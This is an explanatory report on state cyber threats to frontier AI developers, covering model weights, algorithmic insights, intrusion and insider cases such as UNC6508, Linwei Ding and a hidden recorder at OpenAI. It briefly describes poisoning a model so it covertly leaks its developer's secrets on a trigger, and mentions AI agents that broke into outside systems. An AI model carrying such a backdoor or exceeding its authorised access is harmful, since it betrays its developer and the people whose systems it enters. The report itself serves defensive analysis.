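# State cyber threats to AI developers and their effect on security duties, government policy and openness

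## What AI developers hold and why states might want it

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. American intelligence agencies now treat AI as a matter of national power. Defense One (2026) reported that their 2026 annual threat assessment describes AI as a "defining technology for the 21st century" and gives it far more prominence than the 2024 and 2025 editions did. Governments and companies fear that a foreign state, especially China, will steal, copy or sabotage the most capable models. That fear affects what developers spend on security, what governments ask of them, who may use which model, and how much research anyone publishes.

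### How a model is made and served

These models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers train a network by running examples through it, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of developing an AI model. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train a neural network on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model on narrower datasets and reward it for good answers. Post-training needs less computing power but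 a great deal of human labour, and a growing share of recent progress has come from it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

To serve the finished model, the company loads the weights onto chips in data centres. Customers then send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Engineers usually add filters that block harmful requests or answers. Customers see the model's output but have no access to the weights. A model offered only in this way is closed-weight. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and retrain it. Most of the discussion of theft concerns closed-weight models, because there is no point in guarding a copy of a file that anyone can download.

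### The assets

Weights concentrate more value in one place than anything else an AI developer holds. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused its study *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because they combine the results of all the expensive inputs to training, namely computing power, data and technique. Reproducing a model requires all three inputs, but someone who has the weights file needs only chips to run it and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). An engineer could memorise the architecture, and a thief might infer it from the file itself. The defender's one natural advantage is that frontier models run to terabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document.

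Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. They range from the architecture to recipes for cleaning data and methods for running a finished model faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Insights sit in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. They are often compact, and some fit into a few sentences. The experts RAND consulted thought that even something as important as the attention mechanism, on which most of today's leading models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call.

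Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and good engineers to apply it, but they can then use it in every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had stolen the method before its publication would not have gained a working model, but would have had an advantage in building each later one.

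Training data are less valuable to steal because developers scrape much of the material from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so seldom have exclusive control of it. An attacker may be more interested in corrupting the data. Developers sell their models' outputs, the answers that a model gives, but a competitor can use enough of them to train an imitation. An attacker can also damage a data centre, cut it off, or enter it to reach what it stores. RAND's catalogue of ways to get at model weights includes armed break-in and military takeover.

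A company cannot recall a stolen weights file. The thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The copy runs without any connection to the developer's servers, so the developer cannot watch for abuse, tighten the filters or close the account, as it could with an ordinary customer. The thief can also make further identical copies. In 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both were leaks rather than espionage, but stolen weights are just as hard to recover.

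### Theft, tampering and disruption

Security engineers have three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and theft violates it. Integrity means that data and programs stay as their owner intended, and tampering violates it. Availability means that a system works when its users need it, and disruption violates it. The US Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) makes the same distinction for malicious software, which may expose, manipulate or delete data.

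For an AI developer, theft means copying weights or insights. Tampering could mean planting poisoned examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves in response to a certain trigger. Disruption could mean knocking out a data centre halfway through a training run. These categories can overlap. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with a model to commit theft, poisoning it so that it later covertly leaks its developer's secrets.

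Both RAND studies deal almost entirely with confidentiality. This was a choice of scope, not a finding that sabotage is unlikely. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what mattered most for AI security. The top-ranked item was a national strategy to deter states from theft or sabotage.

### Four routes

In public debate, "the threat" tends to cover four things that differ in what the developer loses and what would stop them.

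Intrusion is breaking into a computer system from outside. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, which the US government attributed to China in 2024, hackers broke into telecommunications companies and stole customers' communications. Hackers can break into an AI company in the same way, using a stolen password or an unpatched software flaw.

Insiders can steal without breaking in because they already have legitimate access. A foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee. It can also have its own agent apply for a job at the company and wait for them to gain access.

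A rival can copy a model through its public interface without taking the weights. It signs up as a customer, asks the model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is not improper in itself. According to Bengio and colleagues, DeepSeek used the outputs of its large reasoning model R1 to improve its own smaller models. Distillation becomes contentious when the outputs come from someone else's model.

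Hostile use of a model need not take anything from its developer. The attacker uses the service much as any customer would, and the victims are third parties. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, her testimony to the House intelligence committee as US Director of National Intelligence, Gabbard (2026) gave the example of hackers who used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort government bodies, health services and religious institutions. She did not say that they worked for a state.

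A real operation may combine several of these methods, for instance by using a bribed employee's password to get into the network. Distinguishing them is still useful because they require different defenses. Secure storage for the weights doesn't stop a customer from copying the model's answers, for example, and a bribed engineer isn't affected by a ban on certain customers.

### What a state has that a criminal group lacks

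RAND's scale of attackers gives a rough sense of the gap between criminal groups and states. A well-known criminal group might put ten experienced professionals on a target for several months, with a budget of up to $1 million. The most capable states might commit 1,000 people for years and spend up to $1 billion on each of their few highest-priority operations, with skills years ahead of anything public. RAND drew up these thresholds with experts, and nobody has measured them. If anything, the budgets understate the gap, because a state reuses the tools and footholds it has built, so its next operation costs far less than the same operation would cost a newcomer.

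States can also be patient. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded intrusion groups, go undiscovered for years. The scale of state hacking is hard to establish from outside. RAND cites press reporting that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a remark by former FBI director Christopher Wray implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The second figure is one government's estimate of its rival, so it deserves some caution. The Congressional Research Service describes criminals as less inventive than states but still often highly effective.

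Unlike other attackers, a government can also order its own companies and citizens to cooperate, and can shield its hackers from prosecution. The Congressional Research Service adds that states direct private firms and criminal groups to carry out attacks for them, which makes state and non-state attackers harder to tell apart. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign service working in secret, but RAND warns that a developer will have a much harder time defending itself if its own government regularly uses state power for such operations at home.

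The divide between states and less capable attackers is less clear for supply-chain attacks. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated it feasible even for amateurs to slip malicious code into the open-source software that AI development depends on. But tampering with hardware takes physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a long presence at a supplier, which states are much better placed to get.

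Gekker and colleagues conclude that the threat from states is more than any single company can meet. Several of them work for firms that sell AI security services, as their paper discloses, and the paper shares authors with both RAND studies, so the agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than it might seem. The conclusion is still plausible, because few companies of any kind plan their defences around an opponent with a billion dollars and a decade of preparation.

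### The four states in the official assessments

American assessments name the same four states every year, with China first. The 2025 assessment, as MeriTalk quoted it, called China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to American networks and described a campaign to gain access to critical infrastructure before a crisis. In March 2026, Gabbard said that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030.

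Russia and China are the two most persistent and active cyber threats, according to the 2026 testimony, and both continue to develop their capabilities. North Korea steals both money and intelligence. Its cryptocurrency heists "probably" brought in $2 billion in 2025, which helps to pay for its weapons programme. Iran still seeks access to American government and private networks, although American and Israeli attacks had badly weakened its leadership and armed forces by March 2026.

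These are the judgements of one party to the rivalry. In her statement, Gabbard makes separate judgements about Chinese hacking and Chinese ambitions in AI, but she does not claim that China, or any of the other three, has stolen a model from an AI company.

### Attribution, and what "likely" means

Attribution is the judgement of who was behind an operation. Capable hackers disguise their activity as legitimate, delete records of it and set up new servers for each attack, so investigators have to work from incomplete evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, they examine the techniques and malicious software used, trace the servers that controlled the software, and consider who would have wanted the victim's data. They also compare their findings with what governments and security firms already know, and test rival explanations.

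Investigators name who they think is responsible and state their level of confidence. High confidence means they see no reasonable doubt and no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, but alternatives remain possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

The Congressional Research Service also ranks those who make such claims. A court's finding of guilt carries the most authority, followed by an indictment and then an official statement. Security firms rank lower. They usually publish technical evidence but rarely have access to classified intelligence. Press reports that rely on unnamed officials rank lower still, and victims' claims rank last, as "conjecture". This ranking is awkward for AI because much of the public evidence comes from the developers themselves. A developer's claim deserves weight closer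 to a security firm's if the developer publishes its technical findings, but not if it merely names a country. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official attributions mention evidence and that few state a level of confidence or likelihood.

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the grounds are for that estimate. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the official American vocabulary for likelihood. On its seven-step scale, "likely" and "probably" mean a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99 per cent. An agency that judges a state "likely" to be responsible is therefore allowing a 20 to 45 per cent chance that it is not.

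According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it, and analysts must now state their confidence and give the basis for it. A veteran writer and editor of intelligence assessments says in The Cipher Brief that "a tiny percentage" of the thousands he has handled used the official framework, although words like "likely" appear in them constantly. An outsider usually can't tell whether "likely" in a public statement refers to the official probability range or has only its everyday meaning.

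## What is known about state intrusions into AI companies

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has broken into a frontier developer and taken its model weights. The cases on record are more limited. A hacker copied technical discussions from OpenAI in 2023. Chinese and Russian groups got into Microsoft-run email systems. A China-linked group spent more than two years inside a North American research institution, looking for AI research among many other things. Security companies have also published statistics on the hacking of technology firms in general, which are easy to mistake for statistics about AI developers.

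### OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two people who knew about it. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The hacker therefore took algorithmic insights, and nobody outside the company knows how valuable they were.

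OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. Their reasons were that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and that they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI has not published its grounds for that belief, and a company that does not call in the FBI is poorly placed to rule out a state. The case is not evidence of state espionage, but it does show that a developer can keep a breach quiet for about fifteen months.

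In October 2024 OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of being based in China, had sent malicious attachments to its employees while posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. OpenAI said its security systems stopped the messages before they reached work inboxes. Being based in China would not establish that the group works for the Chinese government.

Microsoft, which trains its own models and hosts OpenAI's, suffered two state intrusions in 2023. In May and June, hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key, a credential Microsoft's servers use to certify users' identities, to open customers' mailboxes, including that of the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in 2024 that the State Department had noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had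 obtained the key.

The other intrusion reached Microsoft's own corporate email. In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service tried a few common passwords against many accounts, a method called password spraying, until they got into one on an old test system with no second login check. From there they got into the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft noticed about seven weeks later. In March 2024 it said the hackers had used secrets found in the emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems.

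Neither investigation reported the loss of an AI model. The Chinese group wanted government correspondence, and the Russian group began by looking for what Microsoft knew about it. The cases matter here because Microsoft is among the best-resourced defenders in the industry, and because AI researchers share much of what they know by email and chat.

### CrowdStrike's 58 per cent

In June 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that groups linked to China were behind more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector between 1 April 2025 and 31 March 2026. Its press release was headlined "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build".

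The sector is much wider than AI and includes computer hardware, semiconductors, software, and IT services and consulting, as TechInformed reported. Frontier developers are a handful of companies among thousands, and neither the press release nor CrowdStrike's summary of the report identifies one as a victim. The Chinese operations in that summary have little visible connection with AI. One group targeted mail servers in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government communications. Another used password spraying against more than 340 organisations, most of them American and spread across many industries. A third repeatedly exploited software flaws at North American technology companies and kept its access.

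The headline figure also excludes the operations of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group. TechInformed reports that CrowdStrike left them out because they were numerous enough to skew the result. Without them, the breakdown is 58.5 per cent China, 22 per cent North Korea, 14.6 per cent Iran and 4.9 per cent Russia. The group gets its members hired as remote IT workers under false identities, mainly to earn money for the regime. CrowdStrike attributes to it 47 per cent of all state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions in the sector, meaning those in which a person works inside the victim's system by hand. If both percentages rest on the same kind of count, including the group would cut China's share to about 31 per cent and raise North Korea's to about 59 per cent. There is a fair case for the exclusion, since a fraudulent job application differs from a break-in, but readers who see only the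 headline figure would not know that it depends on that choice.

The number of intrusions may be small. CrowdStrike's press release and summary give shares without a count. The four shares exactly match 24, 9, 6 and 2 intrusions out of 41, though larger totals would fit too. If the total were 41, a few more or fewer detected operations would move the Chinese share by several points.

CrowdStrike bases the claim about AI on China's policy of becoming self-sufficient in key technologies, from which it infers that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target". That is a reasonable inference about what China would want, but it isn't evidence of what China has taken, which is the subject of the headline. CrowdStrike also gives another motive for many of the intrusions, which is that hackers can use a technology supplier to get into its customers' networks. North Korean hackers used this approach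 when they compromised Axios, a free software component (unrelated to the news outlet) that developers download 100 million times a week.

CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its summary ends with an invitation to try the product. But it also tracks more than 280 hacking groups and responds to break-ins, so its count of who attacks technology firms should be taken seriously, though the headline about stolen AI deserves less weight. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes hacking and combats it under the law, and rejected what it called smears made on the pretext of cybersecurity.

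### UNC6508

No one has reported that the best-documented Chinese operation with AI among its aims affected an AI company. The group behind it is UNC6508, Google's label for hackers it links to China. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, June 2026) describes the group's methods in enough technical detail for other defenders to search their own networks for traces of it.

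The earliest known break-in took place in September 2023 at a medical research institution in North America. The group got into a server running REDCap, a program that researchers use to build surveys and databases, but Google could not establish how. Three months later the group installed custom malware, which Google calls INFINITERED. It recorded the username and password of anyone who logged in and hid them in one of REDCap's database tables. When administrators upgraded REDCap, the malware copied itself into the new version.

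It collected passwords in this way for more than a year. The hackers then found that some of the passwords also worked on the institution's main network, and used them to take over an administrator's account. Many office email systems let an administrator set a rule for messages that contain certain words, usually to enforce company policy. The hackers wrote a rule that sent a blind copy of each matching message to their own Gmail account, so they did not need to break into individual mailboxes. They named the rule "Patroit", apparently a misspelling of "patriot". Google had not seen a China-linked group steal data this way before. The hackers remained active at the institution until November 2025.

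The rule shows unusually directly what the hackers wanted. It contained nearly 150 search terms, according to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*. Whitsell and colleagues sort them into geopolitical and military strategy, advanced technology and medical research, along with the email addresses and phone numbers of people in those fields. They list AI alongside uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and American military operations in the Indo-Pacific. One term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in the Chinese province of Guangdong in July 2025. The hackers stole email, and Google has not published how much of it concerned AI or whether any of it was useful.

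In September the same group appeared in the quarterly review of hacking and AI, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), this time with AI in the foreground. As Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* summarised it, UNC6508 specifically sought proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. This was Google's example of a wider trend, in which both spies and extortionists went after AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026, and did so beyond "AI labs and frontier AI companies". The phrase suggests that Google had seen attempts on AI companies as well, but the coverage describes none by a state. (Google also suspects UNC6508 of running AI models on hijacked cloud servers, which is a matter of how hackers use AI.)

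The attribution is stronger than most. Whitsell and colleagues have high confidence that a single group carried out the operations they describe, because the operations shared servers, used the same malware and targeted the same kinds of victim. But the evidence linking the group to the Chinese state is weaker, mainly that its interests match those of earlier Chinese espionage. The hackers made attribution harder by routing their traffic through hijacked home routers and similar devices inside the United States.

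Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, denied the September findings to NBC News, according to *谷歌：中國把AI放在竊取網路上運作以躲避偵測*, a report by 世界新聞網, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. He said that China opposes hacking and combats it under the law, in almost the same words the embassy had used about CrowdStrike. His denial was general and did not address the technical evidence. Google also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with Chinese AI companies and sells security services. But it published the malware's signatures and detection rules, so outside specialists can check the core of its account.

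### Congress asks the companies

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and how the companies protect those weights. Reuters saw the letters first. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of the Reuters story, that Khanna argued China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click by stealing an advanced model's weights, and that the same theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

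Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy responded immediately to Reuters, and no company appears to have published an answer in the following week. The companies may prefer to reply in private. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, but he cannot compel them to reply because his party is in the minority.

Two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, had asked related questions in the spring. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) announced their letter to nine AI companies, which asked, among other things, how the companies detect Chinese espionage. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quoted the version sent to Amazon, which focused on staff, asking how many Chinese nationals the company employs and how many of them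 can access model weights. Khanna asked for a list of attempts, which would bear more directly on the record.

### Why there are so few known thefts

Alper notes that few cases are known in which anyone with hostile intent stole model weights. Criminals have done it, though. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes several extortion cases from the second quarter of 2026, in which thieves stole private models, prompts and source code from North American and European firms in technology, healthcare and the media. One healthcare company lost drug research along with a model, and the thieves threatened to publish both unless it paid.

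Those thefts came to light because the thieves wanted ransoms and had to tell their victims, whereas spies try to keep their thefts secret. A record made up of ransom cases is therefore what one would expect whether states had stolen nothing or had stolen a good deal and kept quiet.

The absence of public reports that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights is more reassuring if such a theft would probably have become public by now. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent estimate that a theft has happened, a figure invented for illustration. If 90 per cent of such thefts would have become public, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent. If only 30 per cent would have, the estimate should fall only to about 15 per cent. People disagree mostly about how likely a theft is to become public.

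Two pieces of evidence suggest that no such theft has happened. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in an earlier edition of its tracker that it had observed no direct attacks on frontier models by the skilled groups that usually work for states. Google is well placed to see such attacks because it develops frontier models, runs one of the largest cloud services and investigates other companies' breaches. According to Alper, OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported many cases of distillation by Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which would have less reason to do this if they already had the weights. This inference is loose, because an intelligence service might steal a model for its own use and never pass it to a commercial firm.

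However, victims have often noticed intrusions late. UNC6508 went undetected for more than a year, and Google told CyberScoop that the known victims were probably only a fraction of the total. A customer discovered the 2023 Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. These cases are weaker evidence that the theft of model weights would go unnoticed, because all of them involved email. A rule that forwards messages one at a time can run unnoticed for months, but it cannot transfer a file of several terabytes. The cases are much more relevant to algorithmic insights, because the "Patroit" rule would have forwarded a few paragraphs on a training method without causing unusual activity on the victim's network.

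A company might also notice a theft and not disclose it, as OpenAI did in 2023. That breach became public only because people talked to a reporter. Google informed the victims of UNC6508 but withheld their names. Some information is classified. Axios reported classified briefings between Congress and leading AI firms, and a joint report on Chinese AI models published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) has a classified annex. None of the report's five public findings is about a break-in at an American developer. The closest is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The annex's existence doesn't show what is in it, but it means the government may know things that are not public.

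Companies also cannot always conceal an intrusion. If a leading company's model weights were stolen, its security team and executives would know, as would probably its cloud provider and several government agencies. News of the OpenAI breach leaked even though far less was at stake. AI companies sometimes publish damaging news about themselves. Alper mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI agents broke into outside systems, but in those cases the victims could have reported the break-ins first.

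The lack of public reports is modest evidence that no state has copied a frontier model's weights in bulk. It is hardly any evidence about whether states have taken algorithmic insights, because these are easier to steal undetected and a company may never be able to tell that it has lost them.

### What would settle it

Better evidence would have to come largely from the companies. Khanna's request for known attempts is a start, but an answer of "none" would mean little unless the company also explained what it could have detected. The answer would be stronger evidence from a developer that logs every access to its weights, measures all data leaving its network and keeps those records for years than from one that had not looked. It would also help to know when each attempt began, when and how the company found it, and how far the attacker got. A list of attempts that all failed at the first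 step would support the view that thefts have not happened, while a list on which some attackers had been inside for months before discovery would suggest that others are still there.

Companies can also estimate how often they would fail to notice a theft. A developer can hire a skilled team to try to steal a decoy file the size of a real model, without warning the staff who are meant to detect it. The lower the share of attempts that go undetected, the stronger the argument that an absence of detected thefts means none occurred. The test would understate how often a state would go undetected, since hired testers have less time and money.

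Searching old records for signs of newly discovered methods could help companies detect past intrusions. Google found INFINITERED at multiple organisations in the United States and Canada, and has published what others need to search for it. If one AI developer found a state group in its network and shared the traces, other developers could check whether the same group had been in theirs.

A theft could be discovered if the stolen model appeared in public. The model would be hard to disguise because it would assign nearly the same probabilities to the same words as the original, even on strange inputs that no imitator would have thought to copy. Heavy retraining could make the resemblance harder to recognize, and outsiders could not compare the original with a model that a military or intelligence service used only internally. To learn of that kind of theft, they would have to wait for a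 defector, an indictment or a government's decision to declassify what it knows.

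## Insiders, recruitment and the vetting of staff

The fullest public account of AI secrets being taken from an American developer comes from the prosecution of a Google engineer who copied documents he was allowed to read for his job. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recorder in a meeting room. Cases like these add to calls to keep foreign nationals, especially Chinese nationals, out of sensitive jobs at AI companies.

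### Four kinds of insider

A recruited agent works for a foreign government, usually for money. One such agent was Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East for Twitter. Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022), which draws on the Justice Department's account, reports that a Saudi official gave him a watch worth $42,000 and paid $200,000 into a Lebanese bank account in his father's name. In return, Abouammo looked up private data on users who criticised the Saudi royal family. A background check at hiring would not have caught him, because the official approached him after he joined. Twitter had a better chance of catching him by checking which users' data he viewed, since a partnerships manager has little reason to read a dissident's private details.

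A coerced employee doesn't want to help a foreign service but fears what will happen otherwise, perhaps to relatives in another country. Vetting may turn up debts or secrets that the service could exploit, but it can't predict that the police will visit the employee's parents next year. The company needs the employee to report the threat. People are more likely to do so if they expect help, and they will hide the contact if they expect to lose their jobs or visas for reporting it.

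Some insiders steal secrets for their own gain and take them to a new job or a start-up without a government asking them to. The warning signs are bulk copying, undeclared outside work and a sudden resignation, so the useful defences are monitoring what data leaves the network and reviewing employees' activity before they go.

Some insiders leak information without meaning any harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations and conference talks among the major risks to algorithmic insights, and the experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could readily exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures. Screening does little to prevent careless leaks, because loyal people also talk too much. Training helps somewhat. Compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people hold all of it, limits how much any insider can reveal, but it also slows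 research because colleagues can no longer discuss each other's work freely.

### Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading company files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied text from the files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The indictment put the total at more than 1,000 files. At trial, prosecutors cited more than 500 files and over 2,000 pages.

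The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Ding had taken know-how for training and running models, which is most useful to someone who can build a large data centre. The charges did not cover any model's weights.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He did not tell Google about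 either company.

Google first caught Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account from China. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made nineteen months before. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

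Google had many of the controls that security specialists recommend. It logged file transfers, limited sensitive documents to staff whose work required them, and automatically reduced the network access of employees travelling to China. Ding got around these controls with a note-taking application and help from a colleague. Google had records of his uploads throughout, but did not search them until it learned about his company.

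In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The espionage statute requires the thief to have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government. That government need not have sponsored the theft, according to an earlier ruling in the case reported by Courthouse News.

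Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions in August. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Much of the indictment's evidence about the Chinese state comes from after that period. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in December 2023, and a Zhisuan memo about serving state bodies dates from the same month.

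The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", although in August he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October.

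As things stand, Ding is a thief who acted for his own gain. The Chinese state might have benefited if his company had succeeded, but the court did not find that he intended to help the state. His case is therefore weak evidence that China has spies in AI companies, and much better evidence that a well-defended company can fail to notice an ordinary thief for a year and a half.

### The recorder at OpenAI

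Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) describes the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer. The case has not been tried, and everything said here about his conduct is an allegation. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Investigators believe Alfozan had put it there two days earlier. Cameras showed him near the room many times, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there. He had asked an internal tool where the company's leaders sat and met. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife had asked how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

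The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026), prosecutors said by late November that they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on his computer, made throughout September, and that he had uploaded some to Dropbox. If so, OpenAI had missed weeks of other recording, although it found the conference-room device quickly.

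The only charge reported in October was using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison and requires no link to a foreign state. Prosecutors raised Saudi Arabia when they argued against bail. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* (Metz and Mekelburg) reports that, according to the Justice Department, a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his bond in full. *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* (UA.News) reports that prosecutors also said he had searched for information about meetings with a Saudi ministry and with HUMAIN, the state's AI company.

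These contacts have several possible explanations. A royal who recruits an engineer for an AI project may be offering him a job, and an engineer who wants the job may steal on his own initiative to make himself more valuable. Governments also often help citizens arrested abroad. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say that he has lived in the United States for fifteen years and was about to become a citizen, that his wife had to leave under immigration rules, and that the electronics in his home monitor things like water use and the cat's litter box. OpenAI says it has seen no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

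A magistrate judge refused Alfozan bail in October. In November the trial judge, Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's case, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge. Alfozan has since been freed, and prosecutors want him back in custody because of his Saudi ties, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

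Whatever the court decides, a recorder of this kind could pick up algorithmic insights without touching the company's network.

### A claim of 90 per cent

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon said on a podcast that China already has spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had spent three years researching pre-training at the two companies and resigned from Anthropic in September over the dangers of AI. He told the host, Patrick Bet-David, that he was 90 per cent sure. He argued that a lead over China is worth little if China can steal the latest advances at any time.

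Coxon compared AI companies with defence contractors. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reported him as saying that the AI companies do little vetting and have put fast hiring of global talent ahead of counter-intelligence. That is a reason to think a spy could get in, but it isn't evidence that one has. Neither NDTV's account nor that of the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relays the South China Morning Post, mentions a suspect, a document or an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible.

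Coxon could still be right, because even a small chance that any given employee is a spy makes it likely that the companies have at least one. Suppose they have 5,000 employees between them, a number chosen only for the arithmetic, and each has the same independent chance of working for Chinese intelligence. If that chance is about one in 2,200, it is 90 per cent likely that at least one does. Many people who know the history of espionage would not find that absurd. But a spy in a contracts office is a much smaller problem than one who manages access to the weights, and Coxon's figure doesn't distinguish between them.

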